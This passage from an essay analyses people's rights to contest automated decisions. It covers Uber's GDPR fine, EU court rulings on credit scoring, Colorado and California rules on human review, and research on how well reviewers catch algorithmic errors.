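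The government's argument has merit. A developer decides how the next version of its model will behave, and a customer may not notice a small change until it matters. An army that relies on a system has good reason to worry that the supplier could make the system refuse a task during an operation.

But nearly every company that supplies regularly updated models has the same power, including those that ask for no assurances. Anthropic differed because it had said in advance which uses it opposed. A military customer might think such a supplier more likely to interfere, but it also knows what the supplier objects to. If a supplier can lose government work for stating its limits, others have a reason to keep quiet about theirs, which would leave the government knowing less about the risk.

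An operator can depend less on a model's developer by keeping a fixed copy of the model and testing each new version before switching. A change to one layer of a system also does not necessarily affect every customer. xAI said the July fault affected only the chatbot on X because the underlying model had not changed. A fixed copy would address much of the Pentagon's worry about interference, though the operator would also keep the copy's faults until it accepted an update. It would not address Anthropic's worry about weapons and surveillance, because once the government held the copy, the company would have to rely on the government's assurances, which the two sides could not agree on.

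### How free an operator should be

The best argument for operator control is that the operator is accountable for the decisions. In Houston and Idaho, the teachers and the participants sued the public bodies that used the systems, and those bodies had to change their practices. It would be unfair to hold an agency responsible for a system that its supplier can alter or restrict at will. Operators also know their setting, like the doctors who understood why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records. A developer has to write limits for thousands of customers whose circumstances it cannot see.

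OpenAI raises a related concern about its own power. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality "at a very broad level". Anthropic's limits could raise the same concern. Voters and courts can, at least in principle, hold a government to account for surveillance, but they have much less power over a private company's list of forbidden uses.

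However, the people at risk when an operator can change a system freely often have the least influence over the operator. In 2011 Idaho's health department, as operator, changed its formula, cut people's budgets and could not explain the cuts. People whom a government might put under surveillance are not party to its contract with a developer, and secrecy may prevent them from ever bringing a case. For them, a limit that the operator cannot remove may be the only protection before the harm occurs. Standing instructions increase the danger because one person can rewrite them in minutes, as somebody at xAI did before dawn in May.

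A developer's limits are a poor substitute for law, though, because the developer can also drop them. Nothing outside xAI stopped it from changing Grok's instructions, so an operator that relied on xAI for protection would have had none. It seems better to let operators adjust a system freely within limits set by legislation, and to treat the developer's own limits as an additional safeguard. Legislators should set the limits on uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because limits left to a contract depend on which supplier the government chooses.

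Within those limits, affected people need to know which instructions applied to them. Publishing the instructions helps, but xAI's experience shows that this can reveal little. Its May promise covered the prompt, but in July the old lines came in through other software. The Decoder also reports that Grok's criticism of Musk and Trump had softened by April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. This suggests that the company was influencing answers by other means.

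An operator that uses a language model for decisions about people could instead store, with each decision, the exact text the model received and the model version. This takes little storage or extra work, because the text is short and the software already has it. If a rejected applicant suspected that a new instruction had counted against her, an auditor could run her application several times with the instruction and several times without it. xAI used the same kind of test to find the three problem lines in Grok's instructions.

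## Uber's drivers and the European right to contest

A rejected job applicant who wants an auditor to test the employer's model needs a legal right to make the employer respond. In the European Union, the first law to consider is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement and usually lets people contest the decisions it permits. Uber, whose software had suspended drivers' accounts, received the largest fine so far under this article.

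### How the drivers lost their accounts

Uber's software monitored how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. CNA reports that it looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. When it detected possible fraud, it temporarily suspended the account. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, permanently shut out those whose ratings stayed low. A suspended driver immediately stopped earning through Uber.

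French drivers complained that Uber had sent them automatic messages with identical wording. Clavey (2026), in *Uber : 825 millions d’euros d’amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs*, reports that a drivers' union and the Swiss association PersonalData.IO established that some drivers had lost their accounts temporarily or permanently. A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, then complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam.

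On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, gives two grounds in its summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had let software alone make decisions that cost drivers their income, and it had not told drivers enough about this. The summary does not divide the fine between the two grounds. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates that the fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum.

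Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine would come to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the 126 covers one year out of five and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, which Uber says were usually brief. The low number also weakens Uber's case, because reviewing each deactivation beforehand would have taken very little staff time, at about one case every three days.

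The two sides also disagree about the facts. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivation, while the authority says software permanently deactivated drivers with persistently low ratings. The outcome of the appeal may depend on what each side counts as human involvement.

### What Uber had to change

The decision did not require Uber to change its software. The European Data Protection Board lists a fine as the only measure and says that Uber had already stopped the violations. Paganini (2026) reports in *When the Algorithm Fires You* that Uber complained the authority had examined old policies.

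Even if Uber had still been suspending drivers in this way, it could have complied without changing the software's logic. As PPC Land points out, the GDPR does not prohibit scoring or deactivating drivers. Uber broke the law because nobody assessed a case before the driver lost his income, and the authority's published grounds do not concern how often the software was right. Uber could have had an employee with the power to block a suspension examine each case, while keeping the same methods for detecting detours and averaging ratings, and the same cut-offs.

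Drivers who went to court got a similarly narrow remedy. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court annulled Uber's automated decisions about a small group of drivers and gave the company a week to restore their accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court heard only the drivers' side because Uber did not appear. The order did not require Uber to change its fraud software.

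Regulators can go further and, under the GDPR, order an organisation to bring its use of data into line with the law, or ban that use. In 2021 Italy's authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company, and ordered it to check regularly that its algorithms gave accurate results and to prevent discrimination against riders through customers' ratings. This is close to an order to repair the system, but the decision to make it was the regulator's rather than a rider's.

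Another lawsuit could put more pressure on Uber to change how it operates. WIE International, a Dutch foundation suing Uber on behalf of drivers, claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay for each ride and automatically allocating rides. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already treated ride allocation and price calculation on ride-hailing platforms as automated decisions. An employee can review 126 deactivations a year, but nobody can review every fare before a driver accepts it. If the foundation wins, Uber will have to show that an exception applies or redesign how it sets pay.

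### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. National Law Review gives loss of income, refusal of credit and rejection of a job application as examples of significant effects. The article can cover a simple written rule as easily as a trained model.

Operators can try to avoid the article by having an employee approve what the software proposes. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a team in Kraków had investigated every suspected fraud by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber could not cite a case in which its staff had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to deactivate him permanently.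 Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* adds that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

In March 2025 the Dutch authority proposed a similar test in draft guidance. A reviewer must have real power to overrule the software and must use that power when a case calls for it. Agreement alone proves little, because if the software is right in 99 cases out of 100, a careful reviewer will also agree with it 99 times. Still, an employee who never disagrees looks like a rubber stamp, and *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet*, a consultant's column in Cash.Online, calls such approval "automation in a tie". A court would learn more from what the reviewer read, how long the review took and whether the driver had a chance to reply. Evidence on how well reviewers do this work is mixed.

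Credit scoring raises a harder problem, because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a complaint against SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that only the lender made decisions.

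The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the model and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so. The court also settled an old dispute by reading Article 22 as a prohibition, so an operator can violate it even if the person never objects.

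This helps the loan applicant whose small bank rents its scoring system, because she can take her dispute to the company that built the model and can change it. She can still contest only her own score, and the bank may say it gives the score little weight. She would then need evidence of how the bank decides, such as how often it lends to people with a score like hers.

### The exceptions and the three safeguards

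An operator may leave a significant decision to software in three situations. The decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, a law may authorise it, or the person may have given explicit consent. If a law authorises it, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In the other two cases the operator must offer at least these three:

- **Human intervention.** The person can have someone at the company deal with the case.
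- **A chance to state a view.** He can tell that person things the software did not know.
- **A chance to contest the decision.** He can argue that it is wrong and ask for a different one.

None of these has to come before the decision takes effect. If Uber had qualified for an exception, it could have suspended a driver at noon and heard his side that evening. Without an exception, someone had to assess the case first, as the authority's deputy chair said when announcing the fine.

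A platform is most likely to invoke the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be necessary for the contract. European regulators do not treat a fully automated decision as necessary if the operator has a workable and less intrusive alternative. For low ratings, a human check was plainly workable. The argument for necessity is stronger for suspected fraud, because a driver who is inflating fares can cheat more passengers while his case waits. Even then, the company could limit the harm with a short suspension and a quick review.

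Consent is of little use to platforms, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and a driver who must tick a box to keep his income has no real choice.

### What "contest" could mean

The GDPR does not define "contest", and lawyers read it in different ways. In the plainest reading, the person can have a human look at the case again. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, describes the safeguard in roughly these terms, as an opportunity to contest the decision with a person. Under joint guidance by European regulators from 2018, the reviewer should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies.

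The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu goes further and treats the right as one of due process. To contest a decision, a person needs to know which data the system used, which norms it applied both in drawing conclusions from the data and in acting on them, what consequences the decision will have, and who is responsible for it. Publishing the algorithm would not be enough. The operator must be able to present the decision as a rule applied to facts, so that the person can dispute the rule as well as the facts.

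Suppose a platform treats three trips in a week as fraud if each was at least 25 per cent longer than the recommended route, and it suspends a driver who had to go round a closed bridge. In the plainest reading, a reviewer could check the recorded distances, find them correct and confirm the suspension. Under the regulators' guidance, the reviewer would have to consider the bridge closure. In Bayamlıoğlu's reading, the platform would also have to disclose the 25 per cent rule and defend it, and the driver could reply that the rule doesn't account for road closures, so it can't distinguish deliberate detours from necessary ones.

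If the driver wins, he gets his account back. Article 22 refers to contesting "the decision", and none of these readings clearly obliges the platform to change the rule before it affects another driver at the same bridge. However, the GDPR also requires platforms to use personal data fairly. A platform that admitted the rule was flawed but left it unchanged would have a weak defence if a second driver complained to a regulator. Bayamlıoğlu's reading makes such an admission much more likely, because it makes the rule itself part of the dispute.

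Some scholars find a stronger basis in the words "at least", which allow further safeguards. Under one of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, operators should use appropriate statistical procedures, reduce the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but the EU court relied on this one in the SCHUFA case. These duties directly concern the system's operating logic. But they are duties of care that a regulator would normally enforce, and they do not let the person the decision went against choose how the system is fixed.

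### Whether other rights reach the logic

Other GDPR rights might help where Article 22 stops. Take a platform that suspends any driver whose last 100 ratings average less than 4.6. One driver has 88 five-star ratings and 12 one-star ratings, an average of

$$\frac{88 \times 5 + 12 \times 1}{100} = 4.52$$

He could raise several complaints.

| The driver's complaint | The right he could use | What he could get |
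|---|---|---|
| One of the one-star ratings was for another driver | Rectification | The platform removes it and recalculates |
| Four passengers marked him down because of traffic | Contesting the decision | A person reconsiders his suspension |
| He does not want the platform to profile him | Objection | The platform stops, unless it has compelling grounds |
| He cannot tell what led to the suspension | Access | An explanation of how the platform used his data |
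| A cut-off of 4.6 is unfair to every driver | No clear right of his own | A regulator may investigate |

An objection affects only the data of the person who objects, and drivers cannot object if the platform processes their data because a contract requires it. Operators planning a high-risk use of data must seek the views of affected people "where appropriate". This could give drivers a say over the cut-off before launch, but operators have wide discretion to decide that asking them is not appropriate.

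Rectification is the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Removing the misplaced rating raises the driver's average only to 4.56, so he stays suspended even though he wins the correction. Removing the four ratings about traffic as well would raise his average above 4.6. But those ratings accurately record what four passengers thought, however unfair they were.

Two rulings by the EU court show how hard it is to rectify an assessment. One, in 2014, concerned people who had applied for Dutch residence permits and wanted to see the officials' legal analysis of their cases. The court held that the facts about an applicant in the file were personal data but that the analysis was not. Applicants could therefore use data protection law to check and correct the facts, but not the analysis.

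Three years later the court took a broader view in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. He still could not use rectification to improve his answers or change the examiner's opinion. He could ask for a correction if someone had mixed up the scripts, lost some pages or recorded the examiner's evaluation wrongly. By the same reasoning, a credit applicant could correct a score that the lender had copied down wrongly, but probably not one produced by a poor model. She would also find it hard to prove a score of 0.73 false, because it is a probability and is compatible with her either repaying or defaulting.

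Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on technology law and ethics at Oxford, think this leaves people with too little control over what companies infer about them. In 2019 they proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would cover inferences that are invasive or damaging to a person's reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before using one, the operator would have to justify three things, and the person could challenge the inference afterwards:

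1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The driver would have something to say on all three. Passengers may mark a driver down for his accent, so their opinions may be a poor basis for judging him. A low average may show that he is unfriendly, which is a weak reason to end his income. And the average is unreliable. If each rating is an independent draw with the same chances, the standard deviation of a single rating is

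$$4 \times \sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12} \approx 1.3$$

and the standard error of an average of 100 ratings is a tenth of that, or 0.13. The driver is only 0.08 below the line, so luck with a couple of passengers could account for the whole gap, much as chance could separate Houston's teachers at the −2 cut-off.

Of these rights, this one would come closest to giving a person a claim against the operating logic. A platform that could not show its average to be reliable would have to collect more ratings, move the cut-off or stop suspending people on this basis, and any of these would change other drivers' results. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that companies' trade secrets and freedom to do business would have to limit the right. People also reasonably disagree about what is relevant. A lender might think that frequent changes of address help predict repayment, and a judge is not obviously better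 placed to decide. The statistical question is easier because an outside expert can check it, and it overlaps with the recital that the court relied on in the SCHUFA case. The other two remain proposals that legislators have left out of the GDPR.

### What the operator has to explain

People have to understand a decision before they can contest it. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the EU court explained what this means in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment suggested she could not afford it.

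The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

For the suspended driver, such an explanation might be that he would have kept his account with two more five-star ratings and two fewer one-star ones, because his average would then have been exactly 4.6. He would learn how to do better next time, which is recourse, but not that the average has a standard error of 0.13 or that the platform chose 4.6 arbitrarily. He would need those facts to contest the cut-off.

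The court also ruled that an operator claiming a trade secret in its method must give the secret part to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The person disputing the decision may still never see it. Houston's teachers had no such procedure, and the judge there could only conclude that the district should drop the scores. Since the European ruling, according to PPC Land, a German court has ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores.

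An operator can give these explanations only if it knows why its system produced a result, which is doubtful for a large language model. In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on draft guidance about explaining automated decisions. According to Mondaq, the draft suggests that an operator using an opaque language model may find compliance practically impossible. If the final guidance keeps this view, the right to an explanation would affect a system's operating logic more than the right to contest does, because an employer could not satisfy it by reversing one rejection. The employer would have to use a model it can explain or put a person in charge of the decision.

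The lawyers writing in Mondaq reply that the law does not require a perfect reconstruction of every computation. A business can still describe the data it used, its policies, the model version, how it validated the model and what human review it offers. But much of this is about how the business runs its system, and a rejected applicant would learn little from it about her own case.

A company can learn more by experiment. Suppose an employer runs a rejected application through its model 100 times, and the model rejects it 90 times. When the employer removes the two-year gap in the applicant's employment, the model rejects it 30 times out of 100. The employer can then truthfully tell her that the gap counted heavily against her, without understanding the model's parameters. The EU court accepted this kind of comparison. The Dutch position therefore seems too strict as a general rule. It makes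 more sense for long and varied documents, where an employer can test only a few of the possible changes and may miss the one that mattered.

### Looser rules and a delayed right

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the United Kingdom's restriction on automated decisions, which had been essentially the same as the EU's. An operator can now also rely on its own "legitimate interests", a much more flexible ground than contract, law or consent. It must tell people about the automated decision and let them state their views, obtain human review and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain under stricter limits. Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's process might also have been unlawful in Britain.

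The British approach drops most of the initial prohibition and relies on safeguards afterwards. This suits a shop that automatically refuses a doubtful refund, but it is riskier for people who don't know they can object. In a survey by the Dutch authority, reported by PPC Land, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands didn't know they could ask for a person to step in. A prohibition gives such people some protection even if they never object, which a right to contest does not.

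The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an operator could use software alone to make a decision even if a person could have made it. A platform in Uber's position could then rely on the contract exception more easily, though it would still need to offer the safeguards.

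Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an operator makes with the help of certain "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, managing workers, scoring credit and allocating public benefits. If such a decision seriously affects a person, the operator must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final choice. It gives no right to contest the decision or have the system changed, but newer EU rules on platform work can require a company to modify its algorithm.

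The Article 86 right to an explanation was due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that the requirements for these high-risk systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 kept the original date because it is in a separate chapter on remedies. But it depends on the same list of high-risk systems, and operators are likely to follow the later date. Until this is settled, a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read a model's score may have to show that the recruiter's role was only symbolic before she can claim an explanation of how the model assessed her.

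## Human review under the new Colorado and California laws

A rejected job applicant in the European Union may have to wait until December 2027 for the right to learn what part a model played in the decision. A Colorado law signed in May 2026 gives applicants a similar right from 1 January 2027, along with the right to ask for a human reviewer. California's new rules take effect the same day, and both states rely mainly on a person to review the decision.

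### What a refused applicant can demand in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, loan, home, insurance, education or access to certain other services. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the software to make the decision alone. Suppose a tool ranks several hundred applicants and the manager mostly interviews those at the top. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) warns that the law may cover this process even though the manager chooses whom to hire.

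The operator must tell people beforehand that it uses such software. If it then refuses someone a job or a loan, she can expect the following:

1. **A notice within 30 days.** It describes the decision and the software's role in plain language. It also explains how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and which kinds of data it used.
2. **Correction of her data.** She can ask for the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected.
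3. **Human review.** She can ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Act requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must know the main factors behind the output, but the developer can keep its source code and model weights secret.

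The attorney general's office filed detailed rules in August 2026, revised them in October and adopted final ones on 19 November. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) summarises the October version, which would give an operator 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it. An applicant notified on the last permitted day could wait 75 days for an answer even if she objected at once, and the employer may have filled the post by then.

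"Commercially reasonable" leaves operators some room to refuse a review. The October version lists factors such as harm to the person, the cost of the review and company size. It presumes that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as food, shelter or required medical care. A refused personal loan would not clearly qualify. But an operator cannot simply assert that a review would cost too much. Under the adopted rules, it must support a refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

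The August version would also have made operators state the principal reasons for a refusal. Mondaq reports that the October version dropped this as a separate requirement, though the phrase remained in some examples. This hurts applicants, because someone who doesn't know why a lender refused her can only guess which evidence to send.

### Whether a successful challenge can reach the model

The Act does not entitle a person who wins a review to have the system changed. She can ask for the decision to be reconsidered, and she can correct facts, but the Act expressly excludes "opinions, predictions, scores" from the duty to correct. The loan applicant with a score of 0.73 could have another person's court judgment removed from her file, but she could not demand a different score from the same facts or a threshold below 0.80.

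The proposed rules of August 2026 went a little further. If a request suggested that the automated decision-making technology (ADMT) had malfunctioned, a review "may include correcting the ADMT and re-performing the decision-making process." The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) illustrated this with three cases.

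| Who objects | What the reviewer finds | What happens to the decision | What happens to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant refused a new lease over rule violations, although investigators had cleared her of some | The software had no record that they cleared her | The reviewer weighs her evidence | Nothing |
| A tenant refused a new lease despite a perfect record | The software seems to have malfunctioned | The company runs the process again, or the reviewer decides afresh | The company can correct it, if possible |
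| A shopper refused a store's credit card | The software worked, and her credit score was below the threshold | The refusal stands | Nothing |

Only the dispute from the tenant with the perfect record comes close to reaching the operating logic, and even she can't require the company to fix it. The company may decide that it can't correct the software and have a person judge her case instead. If it does correct the fault, the proposal doesn't require it to reconsider other tenants whom the faulty version turned down.

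The proposal was weakest on badly designed software. If the software "may have considered the wrong factors", the likely remedy was for a reviewer to look at further evidence from the person who complained. A programming error could therefore lead to a repair, but a badly chosen factor would lead only to an exception for that person. The next tenant whom investigators had cleared would have the same gap in her record and would have to ask for her own review. The store-card example is also hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires a reviewer to consider the relevant evidence. A reviewer who checks that the software applied its threshold correctly learns very little about whether the shopper would repay.

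Developers must also tell operators about material updates within a reasonable time, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings that are likely to affect its results. They must keep version records and change logs for at least three years, but this duty does not require anyone to change a model. A small bank that rents its scoring model should therefore learn when the developer alters it. The applicant gets no such notice, but she can obtain the version number that applied to her, so an investigator could later establish whether the developer had changed the model since her refusal.

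### Who can enforce the Colorado law

An applicant whose lender ignores her request cannot sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The Act leaves existing discrimination law in place, so an applicant who suspects bias can still sue under that law, and both the operator and the developer may be liable. A discrimination judgment could give a company a strong reason to repair its model, but proving unlawful discrimination is much harder than showing that a decision was wrong.

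For now the attorney general cannot act either. xAI, the company behind Grok, had challenged Colorado's earlier AI law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general (National Law Review, 2026). The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one, but the order still applies. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until 17 December, to ask the court to block the new law. The attorney general must wait until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

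He has also told businesses that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and does not define the phrase. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. Its complaint about uncertainty is fair, but applicants face the same uncertainty and have no other way to enforce these rights.

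The Act would also not have helped most of the people whose disputes over automated decisions have gone furthest. Mondaq reports that the attorney general's office reads the law as not applying to state and local governments, which would leave out people like Houston's teachers and Idaho's disabled adults. The Act excludes content moderation, so it would not cover the Instagram user. It also excludes fraud prevention and covers only work that could make someone an employee, so a company in Uber's position would have two arguments for ignoring a suspended driver's request.

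### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy regulator instead gives people a right to opt out of automated technology in significant decisions about them, including decisions on lending, housing, education, work and health care. The business must then decide without it. The rules apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to PYMNTS. If a manager understands a ranking, weighs it against other information and has the power to depart from it, the California rules do not cover the decision, though Colorado's law might. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many systems will also fall outside the rules because the state's privacy law covers only certain businesses.

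A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must analyse the software's output along with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. The business must also explain how to appeal and let the person submit evidence. An opt-out protects someone before any harm occurs, but she has to know in advance that she wants it, whereas she can appeal after a refusal, when she knows what she has lost.

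An employer need not offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess how well they would do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant might want to dispute whether the tool works, but this exception gives her no procedure for doing so.

By early September 2026, California's legislature had also sent Governor Gavin Newsom a separate bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If signed, it would require a person to make the final decision from 1 July 2027. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would also have to provide human review, notice and access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Newsom vetoed a broader bill in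 2025 because of its burdensome notice requirements, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

Opting out stops the model from being used on one person, an appeal may reverse one result, and the No Robo Bosses Act would apply to each dismissal separately. None of them lets a worker or applicant require a change to the model.

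### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All these protections depend on reviewers who notice mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty tool and blame the employee who approved its output. He would require agencies to show that the proposed oversight works in practice before they use a tool.

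Later experiments on hiring and lending support him. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair.

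Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races with comparable CVs. With no advice or neutral advice, they chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time. Even participants who had a low opinion of the recommendations were sometimes influenced by them. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, but the Commission's professionals did not resist bad advice either.

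Reviewers who do disagree with the software can make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking but unhelpful details.

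But replacing the judge with software does not always improve decisions. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk tool's recommendations in a random selection of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, and that the tool alone generally did worse than the judge. The trial involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how other judges would do.

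Human review under the new laws is meant to catch a system's mistakes. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did this while using a risk score to help decide which hotline calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

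The staff in Allegheny County and the better judges had useful information that the software did not. Participants in the hiring experiment had little information beyond the CVs and the recommendation. This difference is a good reason to expect more from an appeal than from a routine sign-off, because the person appealing points to the suspected error and can send new evidence. The experiments do not test this directly, because none of their reviewers was answering a complaint.

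An operator such as a lender could test a reviewer by mixing 100 past cases into her work, 50 with a known error and 50 without. If she corrects 30 of the errors but reverses 10 of the sound decisions, she catches 60 per cent of the errors and spoils 20 per cent of the sound decisions. Colorado's Act requires training for reviewers but not a test like this. The lender could also ask her to form a view before she sees the score.

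### How many wrong denials an appeal system corrects

Even excellent reviewers can help only people who ask for a review. Medicare Advantage, the private version of US public health insurance for older and disabled people, gives some idea of how many do. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments, and patients can appeal against a refusal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that insurers refused about 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

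Suppose that 100 patients are wrongly refused treatment, that they appeal as often as the average patient, and that their appeals succeed at the average rate. The number who get their treatment approved is

$$100 \times 0.115 \times 0.807 \approx 9$$

About two more appeal and lose, and 89 never appeal. Patients with strong cases may well appeal more often than others. If they appealed twice as often as average, about 19 of the 100 would get the decision reversed. 62 of the 100 would have to appeal for half of the errors to be corrected.

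Some of the insurers' reversals also do not mean the original refusal was a mistake. A doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal, in which case the refusal was reasonable given the evidence the insurer had. As in Idaho, the success rate of appeals does not measure the overall error rate.

Not all these refusals come from an algorithm. Insurers also refuse requests because paperwork is missing or after staff apply written criteria, and KFF's figures do not separate these cases from those involving software. Federal rules already require a doctor or another qualified professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The high success rate therefore suggests that a second review with new evidence can lead to approval where the first professional's review did not.

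Colorado's law largely exempts health insurers, and a refused loan differs from a refused operation. A patient often has a doctor who can write the appeal, while a rejected job applicant usually has no one to do this and may prefer to apply elsewhere. The applicant could easily be less likely to appeal than the patient.

### The case for review

For the person who does appeal, human review is much faster than a change to the system. A Colorado operator that kept to the October timetable would answer within 45 days, whereas Idaho agreed in 2016 to replace its budget formula and was still choosing an assessment tool nine years later. A tenant about to lose her home cannot wait for a company to retrain, test and release a model.

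Human review also changes only the disputed decision. A reviewer can renew the cleared tenant's lease without changing any other tenant's score. Changing the software to give less weight to past violations might help her, but it could also raise the scores of tenants who did break the rules.

Above all, a reviewer can consider facts that no model has an input for. An employer could add a field for "cleared after investigation", but not one for every unusual event in people's lives, such as a driver's detour around a closed bridge. A right to human review is therefore worth having however good the software becomes.

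The argument is much weaker when many people have the same complaint. If a tool marks down 100 applicants for caring for relatives and 10 of them appeal successfully, the other 90 still lose, and so will next month's applicants. Reviewers would be the first to notice the pattern. The August proposal would have required operators to keep a written justification for every review, so the attorney general could have found 10 reviewers giving the same reason for overruling the same version of a tool. But the Act does not require operators to look for such patterns or to fix the tool when a reviewer finds one.

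## The European duty to modify a platform's algorithm

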